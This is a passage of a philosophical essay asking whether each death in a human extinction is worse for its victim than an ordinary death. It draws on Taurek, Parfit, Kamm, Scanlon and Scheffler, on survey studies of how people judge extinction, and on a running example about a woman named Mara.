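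Airline passengers have some control over their risk, because they can choose not to fly, and drivers lack full control, because a drunk driver can hit even a careful one. Sunstein argues that few risks are wholly uncontrollable or involuntary, and that we should ask how difficult or expensive it would be for people to avoid them. Someone who can avoid polluted air only by leaving their job and home has a much stronger claim to protection than someone who can avoid a dangerous ski slope by choosing another one.

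Sunstein thinks three kinds of death deserve special attention: those that follow unusual pain and suffering, those that place heavy burdens on other people, and those that add to inequality. Only the pain makes the death itself worse for the victim. If Mara's murder frightens her neighbours so much that they stop going out, the fear is bad for the neighbours. If a factory poisons only poor people, this may be unfair, but a poor person who would have had 40 more good years loses no more than a rich person who would have had the same.

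We can apply the same test to other explanations of a premium. People may want to prevent terrorism because one successful attack encourages another. That is a good reason to spend more on stopping the first attack, but a careful estimate of the deaths prevented already includes the later victims. If stopping an attack that would kill 10 people also stops another that would kill 10 more, we should count 20 deaths prevented. If we also doubled the value of preventing each death, we would count the second attack twice. The same reasoning applies if punishing a murderer deters others.

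Anger is different, because it can be an appropriate response to a wrong. People who would pay more to prevent murders may be responding to what Lazar calls disrespect, not to any further harm to the victim. They may also believe that the state has a special duty to protect people from each other, which is a claim about the government's responsibilities rather than about Mara's loss.

A premium for preventing deaths from a particular cause can lead a government to save fewer lives. Suppose a government has $130 million and can prevent either 10 deaths from terrorism at $13 million each or 20 deaths from flooding at $6.5 million each. With a 100% premium for terrorism, the two options count as equally good. But if each person saved would have 40 more good years, choosing to prevent the terrorism deaths means 400 fewer good years in total. The government could justify that choice if the attack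 would cause enough fear and disruption, but not by saying that each terrorism victim would lose twice as much as each flood victim.

Fear is itself a harm, even when it is out of proportion to the risk. That may be a reason to reassure people, if doing so costs less than removing a tiny risk. Spending to prevent deaths from a dreaded cause can also backfire. If airport security is so tiresome that people drive instead of flying, more of them may die, because driving is much more dangerous.

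A reasonable policy would therefore count pain, fear and disruption separately, instead of adding a premium for particular causes of death. The objection from Sunstein's later article still has some force, since people may not want to pay for protection on terms chosen by experts. But when a premium depends on a factual mistake, it seems better to correct the mistake than to base spending on it.

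### How bad do people think extinction is?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to study how people judge catastrophes that kill most people or everyone. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

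They tested 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Participants read the basic version or one of up to four variants. In one variant, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but not from extinction. In the last, they read that humanity would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", unless everyone died.

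| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The figures are the share of people with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. All the increases over the basic version were statistically significant except the one for the sterility version among American participants, which narrowly missed the usual threshold.

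Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, where no human beings died, which supports the point about victims. The effect of the reminder supports the point about neglect. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the researchers suggest that more people might reach this view if they thought carefully.

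That is possible, but the reminder was not neutral. The researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences and told them what those were, which may have hinted at the expected answer. A reminder to think about each victim and their family might have pushed people the other way. The wonderful future is also much better than most people expect. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, participants on average thought that the future would be about as good as the present if humanity survived.

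We also can't tell from the results how many people think that losing the future matters. With a population of 8 billion, the first 80% of deaths amount to 6.4 billion and the remaining 20% to 1.6 billion, so someone who counted only deaths would find the earlier gap four times as large. To find the later gap larger, people must think that extinction involves a further loss worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone could think the loss of the future is as bad as 3 billion deaths and still give the majority answer.

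The percentages also leave out some participants. In the basic version, 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students did not give the expected ranking, so the researchers did not ask them about the gaps. Some of them may have thought it would be better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in the ruins. Of the whole British sample, about 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, 39% after the reminder and 67% with the wonderful future. The pattern is similar, but the reminder no longer produces an even split.

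People who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause answered differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 of them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Even in the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. This judgment may be why they chose the cause, though working on it might also have changed their views.

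### Later surveys, and the cause of extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that most people think extinction would be bad. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said so, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. Schubert and colleagues had found a higher figure, 78%, but their question had no neutral option.

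Participants thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, but on average they still thought extinction without any suffering would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who died. This suggests many people care about more than the deaths, even if they don't say extinction is uniquely bad.

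These views are hard to turn into a budget. In one of the American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when Coleman and colleagues asked the other sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Researchers also asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among people who had first considered a risk to a city of a million. Yet these people gave extinction no higher priority when they had to weigh it against other issues. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose among these answers.

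Surveys that mention particular causes have mostly asked how likely or urgent they are. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and about 17% AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes two polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Someone can agree because they think AI is likely to kill everyone, without thinking that extinction from AI would be any worse than extinction from an asteroid.

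Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general, and they recommend that future studies also ask about single causes and compare the answers. To test whether people think the cause matters, researchers could describe Asteroid and War identically in every other respect, with every death immediate and painless. They would then need to ask separately about Mara's loss, the outcome and any wrong to her. If people gave War a higher score only on the last question, their answers would fit Lazar's view.

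## Is each death worse when everyone dies?

In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined that he had a toothache and the person next to him developed an equally bad one. We can say that there is now twice as much pain in the room, but nobody there feels twice as much. Lewis concluded that there is "no such thing as a sum of suffering, for no one suffers it". He thought that once one person is in the worst pain anybody can feel, a million fellow sufferers add no more pain.

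Something similar seems true of death. Mara loses 40 good years in both Asteroid and Lightning, however many other people die. Their deaths could still make the outcome worse without making hers any worse for her, though the philosopher John Taurek doubted that additional deaths make an outcome worse.

### Taurek's case against counting

Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) discusses an example from Philippa Foot. You have a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think you should save the five, other things being equal, because five deaths are worse than one.

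Taurek first supposes that David is your friend. Many people think you may then give him the drug. But if you had promised the drug to the five, or if you were an army doctor and the five were your soldiers, liking David would not release you from your obligation. So Taurek argues that if liking David is enough to excuse you from saving the five, you had no obligation to save them in the first place.

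He then supposes that the drug belongs to David. You might tell David that it would be far worse if the five died than if he did. Taurek expects him to ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but not for David. Taurek thinks David may keep his drug, and if the drug is yours, you may give it to David.

His central argument is about what each person stands to lose:

1. A death matters because of what it means to the person who dies.
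2. Each of the six people would lose one life, their own.
3. None of the five would lose any more because the other four died too.
4. So saving the five would not spare anyone a greater loss than David's.
5. So if we care equally about all six, the numbers give us no reason to favour the five.

Taurek would flip a coin, giving everyone a 50% chance, even if the choice were between one person and fifty. Sanders restates the view for one person against ten billion. But if a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, Taurek would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him as the one. When people are in danger, he cares about what each of them would lose, not how much value the world would lose.

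It is hard to deny that nobody loses more because others die too, at least if we leave aside Mara's ties to other people. The conclusion about the coin is much more controversial. In *Two dogmas of deontology*, Norcross (2009) distinguishes rejecting aggregation when we judge how good outcomes are from rejecting it when we decide what to do. We can accept that Mara dies only once without rejecting aggregation in either sense.

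We can also see that Asteroid is worse than Lightning without adding up any losses. In Taurek's examples, different people die depending on which group you save. But Mara dies in both Asteroid and Lightning, and in Asteroid everyone else dies as well. Asteroid is therefore worse for billions of people and better for nobody, except perhaps those whose lives would have been so bad that they are better off dead. If Taurek asked "Worse for whom?", we could point to those billions. But this comparison doesn't tell us how much worse Asteroid is, or what to do when we have to choose between saving different people.

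### What the separateness of persons rules out

Rawls and Nozick both complained that utilitarians treat a society like one big person. This sounds like Taurek, but Nozick was mainly interested in what we may do *to* people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he discusses an angry mob that will kill and burn unless somebody punishes an innocent man. If our goal is to minimize rights violations, it seems we should punish him. Nozick thinks rights are "side constraints", which limit how we may pursue our goals. The man would get nothing in return for his punishment, and "his is the only life he has".

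This would rule out killing Mara to save other people. Its implications are less clear for a rescuer who can reach either Mara or five others, because the rescuer does not use anyone. Nozick writes that there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others", but he is explaining why we may not sacrifice people. He also hopes largely to avoid the question of whether we may violate a constraint to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", which would surely include the death of everyone.

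Rawls accused utilitarians of "conflating all persons into one". *Separateness of Persons*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, considers several things this might mean. One is that people who bear a burden for others receive no compensation. But anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need accepts some uncompensated burdens.

Utilitarians need not treat people as interchangeable. In one example, Connie has only enough anti-venom to save one of two people. She realises that total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Her indifference is wrong, and a utilitarian can agree. If each person's well-being matters separately, Connie should feel torn and regret the death she can't prevent. On this view, when everyone dies in Asteroid, Mara's death is still a separate reason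 for regret, and the other deaths make that reason neither stronger nor weaker.

Some critics object instead to adding up small benefits. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is in severe pain in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can help him only by interrupting a football match. Most of us would help him however many people were watching. But the viewers would each lose only a little, while everyone who dies in Asteroid loses their life. We can therefore put Jones ahead of any number of viewers and still think that eight billion deaths are worse than one.

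Refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off, as Parfit showed. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give everyone else an extra minute. In a community of about 1,051,000 people, if we made this choice once for each person, everyone would gain a year. If we had given everyone else the extra minute each time, each person would have gained about 1,051,000 minutes, or two years.

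An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) points out that most people already believe it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, thinks that the separateness of persons raises questions about adding up losses but does not settle them. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, rejects the claim that we must give up aggregation to take separateness seriously. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, uses separateness to defend aggregation. He thinks five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, other things being equal, because separate people matter independently.

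These replies seem right about counting deaths. The separateness of persons is a good reason not to think of humanity as a single victim of the asteroid, but it is not obviously a reason against counting the people who die.

### Parfit's replies to Taurek

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, quotes Lewis's remarks about toothache and suspects him of confusing a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim, which Parfit thinks is false, is that there is no more suffering when more people suffer. We understand the sense in which one person suffers more from fifty headaches than from one. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering in the same sense. Nobody feels all fifty headaches, but a person who has fifty in a row never feels them all at once either. Parfit asks why, if suffering adds up only when one person feels it, we shouldn't also say that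 it must be felt at one time.

The moral claim is that even if there is more suffering, the outcome is no worse. Lewis may have meant this, and Parfit thinks Taurek holds this view too. The claim isn't confused, but Parfit finds it implausible and doesn't think Taurek's arguments support it.

Death is a little different, because a person can die only once. But if Mara and a neighbour each lose 40 good years, they lose 80 between them. Taurek could accept that total and still deny that it matters morally.

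Parfit also denies that we may do whatever David may do. Many people think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. Taurek infers that, if the choice were ours, we could also save the man's arm and let the stranger die, even if saving the stranger would require no sacrifice from us. Parfit thinks it much more plausible that we may give priority to *ourselves*. On this view, David may keep his drug, but we should give ours to the five. We may also give priority to someone we love, since losing them would be terrible for us.

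This also answers David's question. Taurek thinks it is a moral failing to prefer the worse of two outcomes. Parfit replies that it need not be if the better outcome would require too great a sacrifice from us. Mara could hope that lightning strikes a crowded village instead of her, and still admit that this would be the worse outcome.

Taurek thinks tossing a coin expresses equal concern for everyone. Parfit grants that there is some reason to give people equal chances, and would do so if only two strangers were in danger. But he thinks the five lives outweigh this reason in Taurek's case. He adds, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

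### Can one more person break a tie?

Someone who shares Taurek's doubts may not accept that one outcome can be worse than another, rather than just worse for particular people. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants that five deaths may be no greater a loss than one, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. Kamm and Scanlon develop this idea.

Suppose a boat can rescue either Mara or both Ben and Clara. In *Morality, Mortality*, Kamm argues roughly as follows. It is worse if Ben and Clara both die than if only Ben dies, since Clara's death is bad for her and doesn't help anyone. From an impartial point of view, Ben's death is just as bad as Mara's. We can therefore substitute Mara for Ben and conclude that it is worse if Ben and Clara die than if Mara dies.

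Kamm needs the impartial point of view for this substitution. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) describes how she supports it with the example of Jim and Joe. When one gets a headache, the other's goes away. Each change is better for one of them and worse for the other, but it seems natural to say that things are no better or worse overall.

Taurek's followers could reply that "just as bad" may mean either that the two deaths have exactly the same weight or only that neither is worse. If you can't decide whether a career in law or music would be better for you, an extra £10 a year for lawyers won't settle it. Similarly, adding Clara to Ben's side may not settle the comparison. But Clara's life is worth far more than £10, so it is hard to believe that adding it makes no difference.

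In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds roughly that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. If only Mara and Ben were in danger, their claims would be equal, and the rescuer could toss a coin. If Clara is with Ben and the rescuer still tosses the coin, Clara can complain that her presence makes no difference to the rescuer. Scanlon therefore thinks her claim should break the tie.

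Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this argument relies on combining people's claims, which Scanlon wanted to avoid. Clara's and Ben's claims are each as strong as Mara's, so comparing them with hers one at a time gives two ties. Clara's claim makes a difference only if we put it alongside Ben's, so it is the pair who outweigh Mara. The rescuer could also deny ignoring Clara, since the toss gives her the same 50% chance as the others.

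*Aggregation and Numbers* (Hirose 2004) disagrees and argues that Scanlon can justify saving the greater number without adding losses together. But Otsuka's objection seems strong. Clara can break the tie only because her claim adds something to Ben's. This is awkward for Scanlon, but not for anyone already willing to count people.

### Sixty-four ways to rescue six people

A more recent argument is meant to avoid weighing people against each other. *Save the Five* starts from the premise that we should raise a person's chance of survival whenever this makes no difference to other people.

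Imagine Mara is one of six people, numbered 1 to 6. Somebody rolled a die yesterday, but nobody knows the result. The person whose number came up will be on a small island, and the other five will be on a big one. We have one rescue ship. If we send it to the big island, then as far as we know, each person has a 5/6 chance of being rescued. If we send it to the small one, each has a 1/6 chance.

Now suppose only Mara is in danger and her number is 1. We have two buttons. The "likely" button saves her if the die did *not* show 1, and the "unlikely" button saves her if it did. Clearly we should press the likely button, which gives her a 5/6 chance of survival instead of 1/6.

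Next, suppose that all six people are in danger and we must choose a button for each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If we choose the unlikely button for everyone, we save only the person whose number came up, as if we had sent the ship to the small island. If we choose the likely button for everyone, we save the other five, as if we had sent the ship to the big island.

| People given the likely button | Combinations | Number saved | Average number saved |
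|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 or 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 or 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 or 4 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 or 5 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 or 6 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 5.00 |

(The paper's own table gives a minimum of 0 for some of the combinations in the middle, which seems to be a slip.)

In any combination where Mara has the unlikely button, switching her to the likely one raises her chance from 1/6 to 5/6 and leaves everyone else's the same. So according to the premise, we should switch. We can repeat this for each of the other people until everyone has the likely button, which is equivalent to saving the five. We reach this result without having to say that five people's losses outweigh one person's.

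Taurek's followers could prefer to give the likely button to five people and the unlikely one to the sixth. This has a 1/6 chance of saving everybody, whereas giving everyone the likely button guarantees that somebody dies. But it leaves the sixth with a 1/6 chance of survival when she could have had 5/6 without making anyone else worse off. They could also say that we should save the five if there are 64 options, but not if we can only choose between the islands. But it would be strange if removing options that we shouldn't choose anyway released us from the obligation to save the five.

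A better reply is that in Taurek's original case, we know who will die if we save the five. Taurek was sympathetic to counting lives when people don't know where they will be. He thought that people who bought a rescue ship together might all agree in advance to send it to the larger group, because this would give each of them the best chance of being rescued. But if some of them already lived in the sparsely populated south of their island, they would not have this reason to agree.

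*Save the Five* asks what we would have to learn about the person on the small island to stop being obliged to save the other five. Learning that her surname comes second in the alphabet, or seeing a photograph of her, would hardly be enough. Perhaps knowing a lot about all six people's lives would be enough. But then Taurek's view would apply only to people whom we know well and don't especially care about, and among strangers, we would still have to save the greater number.

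That is a serious problem for Taurek, since almost all the victims of a global catastrophe would be strangers to any rescuer. The argument is less persuasive if Mara knows she is on the small island, because she then knows that sending the ship to the big island gives her no chance. The rescuer can only tell her that, on the rescuer's evidence, this choice gave her the best chance of being saved.

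Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes whom we should rescue, not how bad each death is for the person who dies. If the ship leaves Mara behind, she loses 40 years of life whether it rescues five other people or nobody.

### What Mara loses through other people

Other people's deaths can still affect Mara if she cares about them. Taurek allows for this when he says that for those who love or need David, it would be better if the others died. Suppose that Mara has a ten-year-old son, Leo, and that in a week-long war he dies on Monday and she dies on Sunday. She would spend her last days grieving, which would be bad for her. It would be just as bad for her if an accident killed Leo on Monday and lightning killed her on Sunday. It matters to Mara *who* dies, but if everyone dies, the people she loves are certain to be among them.

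In Asteroid, Mara and Leo die at the same moment, so she never grieves for him. If his death is still bad for her, we shouldn't count the time she would have spent with him as an extra loss, because her 40 lost years already include it. We can add that Leo loses perhaps 70 good years of his own, and that she wanted him to have them.

Nagel's example of the man whose friends mock him behind his back suggests that things we never discover can be bad for us. If so, Mara's death might score 40 + s in Asteroid, where s is how bad Leo's death is for *her*. Epicurus would say that s is 0, because she never experiences Leo's death. Sušnik could say that Leo's death is bad for Mara's life without being bad for Mara.

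Many parents would rather die at 40 and have their child survive than live to 41 and die with their child. This may not show that s is very large, because they may be choosing for the child's sake rather than their own. Mara might also give up a year of her life to save a child she had never met, and we would not conclude that the child's death would have been worse for her than losing a year of her life. It is hard to separate what she wants for herself from what she wants for Leo, and I doubt that parents usually try.

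The size of s may not depend much on how many people die. If everyone Mara knows lives in the same village, she could lose as much in this way from a landslide that destroys the village as from an asteroid. The exception is whatever she loses because humanity has no future. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that future matters to us more than we realise.

A catastrophe can also leave nobody to help. If one building collapses on Mara, her neighbours can dig her out and a surgeon can treat her, and she may live to 80. If every building collapses, she may die of the same injuries two days later. In that case, the scale of the disaster deprives her of almost 40 years of life by making a survivable injury fatal. The scale makes no difference if she would have died instantly in either case.

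There would also be no one left to mourn her. If Mara is dying slowly, she may be distressed that nobody will remember her. If she dies without warning, the lack of mourners is bad for her only if events after our deaths can harm us. Even then, it is odd to count mourning as a benefit to her, since it is largely other people's grief. Perhaps what she really wants is to matter to people, and she did matter to them while they were alive.

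### When people know that it is the end

Émile Torres argues that human extinction could cause the people alive at the time suffering that other catastrophes would not, and calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. When things go badly, people comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. They lose this comfort if they know that it is. Torres thinks that people might then feel hopelessness, despair and panic.

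The idea goes back at least to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator, Lionel Verney, outlives everyone else in a pandemic and is desperately lonely. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it is wrong to have children and that humanity should die out, but he believes the final generation could be so miserable that it might be justifiable to create some new people and phase out humanity more gradually.

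The thesis is useful to people who, like Torres, hold the equivalence view. They don't think humanity's absence is a further loss, but they can still say that an extinction might be worse for each victim than an ordinary disaster.

To see how much worse it might be for Mara, we can compare two deaths she knows about in advance. Suppose that when she is 39, doctors tell her she has exactly a year to live. Her fear makes that year worth only 0.4 of a good year, so her total loss is 40 + 0.6 = 40.6. Now suppose that astronomers tell everybody that an asteroid will kill them in a year. Mara can't console herself with the thought of Leo growing up, the hospitals are closing, and everyone around her is frightened too. If this makes the year worth −0.5, her total loss is 40 + 1.5 = 41.5.

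On these invented figures, knowing that everyone will die adds 0.9 of a good year to what she would have lost anyway. That is a lot of misery for one year, but much less than the 40 years the asteroid takes from her. If eight billion people each lost that much more, the extra loss would total 7.2 billion good years.

The extra suffering depends on what people believe. Everyone has a terrible year even if the astronomers turn out to be wrong, but there is no terror if nobody sees the asteroid coming. A disaster that people expected to kill 99% of humanity might be almost as frightening, although each person could hope to survive. So the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis may be true of many extinctions, but the extra suffering can't make Mara's death worse in our cases, because she dies without warning.

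### Could it be less bad to die together?

In Lightning, Leo loses his mother at the age of ten, whereas in Asteroid nobody is left to miss anyone. Some couples hope to die together so that neither has to grieve for the other, and this can make sense if they are old. If a man would live for only a year after his wife's death, and grief would make that year worth nothing to him, he loses nothing by dying when she does.

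It makes much less sense for Leo. Suppose that growing up without his mother would make his life worse by the equivalent of 3 good years. The asteroid spares him that but takes 70 years from him, so it would be perverse to tell Mara that at least he won't have to grieve.

Perhaps it is also bad to be singled out. If lightning kills Mara, she misses weddings and birthdays that her friends get to enjoy. If the asteroid kills everyone, she misses nothing that anyone else gets. But the deprivation formula compares Mara's life with the life she would have had, not with her friends' lives, so her loss is still 40. She may be less unlucky compared with other people, but this is not much of a benefit, because if it were, we could benefit dying people by shortening everybody else's lives.

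Considering the risks beforehand gives a better argument for sharing the same fate. Suppose Mara could face either of two dangers this year, each of which gives her a 1% chance of dying painlessly. One is a disease that strikes people independently and will kill about 80 million out of eight billion. The other is an asteroid that has a 1% chance of killing everyone at once and will otherwise miss. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases.

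But suppose there are ten people whom Mara loves. With the disease, the chance that she survives but at least one of them dies is

0.99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5%

With the asteroid, this chance is zero, because they either all live or all die. Each of the ten has a 1% chance of dying in either case. If Mara thought only about herself and the people she loves, and nobody knew about either danger in advance, she would have a reason to prefer the asteroid.

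Each person has the same chance of surviving the asteroid as the disease, so her chance of survival can't explain why she should prefer the disease. If the asteroid is still the greater danger, the reason must have something to do with the disease being certain to leave people alive.

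## Is it worse to die when humanity has no future?

If a disease kills Mara, other people can bring up her son, finish her work and remember her. Nobody can do so if an asteroid kills everyone. But these things would not have extended her life, so their absence is not obviously a loss to *her*.

To isolate the question, we can compare two cases that differ only in what happens after a person dies. In the first, lightning kills Mara and humanity carries on. In the second, lightning kills her and every human being becomes infertile the next morning. Nobody else dies early, but in a little over a century no people will be left. Mara's life is the same from birth to death in both cases. If her life went worse for her in the second, then events after a person's death can affect how good that person's life was.

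### Scheffler's two thought experiments

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks how we would react to two situations in which humanity has no future. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after our own deaths. In his doomsday case, you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after you die. He takes his infertility case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which there have been no births for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but everyone knows that the last generation is growing old.

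Scheffler thinks that few of us would be indifferent to the asteroid just because we wouldn't be there to see it. So we care about some things besides our own experiences. He also thinks we would lose interest in much of what we do now. Cancer researchers would have reason to give up, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. The same goes for many people who try to reform institutions, protect the environment, keep a tradition alive or write for later readers. In James's novel, people even lose their appetite for books, food and sex. Scheffler finds this plausible too, though he is less sure of it.

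Some things would matter as much as ever. People would still want relief from severe pain, and they would probably still value their friends. The end of humanity also wouldn't make it pointless to try to put a hotel on your square in a game of Monopoly, because that goal only ever had a point within the game.

Almost everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years, but governments don't treat this as a crisis, and most people carry on with their work. The infertility case differs only in that no new people will replace them, yet it strikes us as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in one respect, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival, because our confidence that what we do is worthwhile depends more on it.

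Scheffler doubts that people in the infertile world are upset only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, or because nobody will look after them when they are old. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, and that robot carers would not be enough to cheer people up. He admits that these are guesses about how people would feel in very strange circumstances.

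He also imagines choosing between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person on earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation. But many people would rather die than spend years alone, whatever they thought about humanity's future. A better test would be whether you would rather die at 79 and have humanity continue, or die at 80 in a world where everyone else lives just as long as they otherwise would but has no more children.

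### What if she never finds out?

Mara dies without warning, so the end of humanity can't make her lose confidence in anything. If Scheffler had shown only that *believing* in later generations keeps us motivated, his argument would not apply to her death.

But he thinks we also care whether the belief is true. Suppose people in the infertile world could either regain a future for humanity or take a drug that made them falsely believe they had one. They would not think the two options were equally good. This suggests that we think the value of much of what we do depends on there really being people after us. If that is right, Mara is like someone who has been on the drug all her life, and some of her work was worth less than she thought, even though she never doubted that it was worthwhile.

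Scheffler allows that we could be wrong to think this way. He finds it hard to believe that cancer research would be just as valuable if humanity were about to disappear. He is less certain about a historian who loses faith in his planned research on the Bulgarian army. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that the value of history depended on later generations more than he realised.

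### Should people in the last generation despair?

Scheffler's lectures appeared as a book in 2013, with comments by four other philosophers. One of them, Susan Wolf, accepts that the news would be unsettling at first but thinks people should eventually "snap out of it", according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*. She discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. Wolf thinks he would have reason to do his homework even then, because people could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

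Wolf's reply is convincing about helping people now, since a patient in pain needs a nurse whether or not there will be patients in 200 years. But it doesn't show that a project would still be worthwhile if its only purpose were to help those later patients.

Harry Frankfurt doubts that our desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler suggests. We may have it simply because natural selection gave it to us. But natural selection presumably also explains why Mara loves Leo, and that doesn't make her love less real or his death less of a blow to her.

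In *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, Seana Shiffrin suggests that we are dismayed by the end of the human practice of valuing things at all, rather than by the end of particular projects. This would explain why someone with no unfinished work might still be horrified by the infertile world. It also makes the loss less personal. If Mara's own projects fail, something has, in an obvious sense, gone wrong in her life, but the practice of valuing belongs to everyone.

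In *That I Should Die and Others Live*, the fourth commentator, Niko Kolodny, discusses the fear of being extinguished. Like Kamm's extinction factor, this fear is about one's own end, not humanity's.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people in Scheffler's cases *ought* to react. He thinks most people's projects mainly help those who are already alive. His example is Alice, who carves an ice sculpture for a single evening. It will melt by dawn, there will be no photographs, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. If Alice learns that humanity is infertile, the same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less.

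He accepts that the end of humanity would make some projects less meaningful, but thinks people could make up for this by taking on others. A cancer researcher could care for current patients, for example. So the lack of later generations need not make anyone's life worse overall, though it may still be appropriate to lament it. This is a good reply to Scheffler, whose characters know what is coming, but it is less reassuring about Mara. If she has spent 15 years on research for later generations and an asteroid kills everyone without warning, she never gets the chance to take on another project.

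Humanity will certainly end one day, which seems to create a problem for Scheffler. If our activities need successors to be worthwhile, then the last generation's activities are not worthwhile, so the people before them were only helping others to waste their time, and so on back to us. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield avoids this by assuming that other people need only continue our projects for a substantial but finite time. Scheffler likewise thinks, in his lectures, that we need only a long future, not an endless one. He isn't sure we have a reason for drawing the line there, and suspects that we just don't know how to think about billions of years.

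### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Scheffler's cases suggest that we care about what happens after we die. It doesn't follow that what happens then is good or bad *for us*. Whether it is depends on what makes a person's life go well.

According to hedonists, only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes. Mara feels neither after she dies at noon, so nothing that happens later can make her life better or worse. Humanity's lack of a future could be bad for her only if she knew about it beforehand and suffered as a result.

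Others think that our lives go better when we get what we want, even if we never find out. On the simplest version of this view, if Mara wants humanity to survive and it doesn't, her life goes worse. Parfit gave an example that makes this hard to believe. You meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly hope that he recovers. Years later he does, but you never hear about it. His recovery doesn't seem to make *your* life better. So we might count only desires about our own lives. Mara's hope that humanity survives would then seem not to count, like your hope for the stranger, but a hope that her own research will cure someone could, because it is partly about her.

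A third group of philosophers think that achievement is good for us in itself. Whether someone has achieved something can depend on what happens later. Suppose a gardener plants an avenue of oaks that will take a century to mature. If the next owner digs them up, the gardener enjoyed the planting just as much, but he achieved less than if they had grown.

### Paula and Ines

The six cases don't specify what Mara cares about. We can imagine two women who, like her, die at 40 and would otherwise have had 40 more good years. Paula lives for swimming, jazz and long dinners. Ines has spent 15 years looking for a cure for an inherited disease, mostly to benefit people who do not exist yet. They enjoy their lives equally.

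If lightning kills Ines, her colleagues will use her results to find the cure 30 years later. Suppose that this success adds as much to her life as 6 good years would, and that it would also have come about if she had lived to 80. If an asteroid kills everyone, there is no cure. Applying the deprivation formula, we get:

| Who dies, and how | Comparison life | Actual life | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
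| Paula, by lightning | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Paula, with everyone else | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Ines, by lightning | 80 + 6 = 86 | 40 + 6 = 46 | 40 |
| Ines, with everyone else | 80 + 6 = 86 | 40 | 46 |

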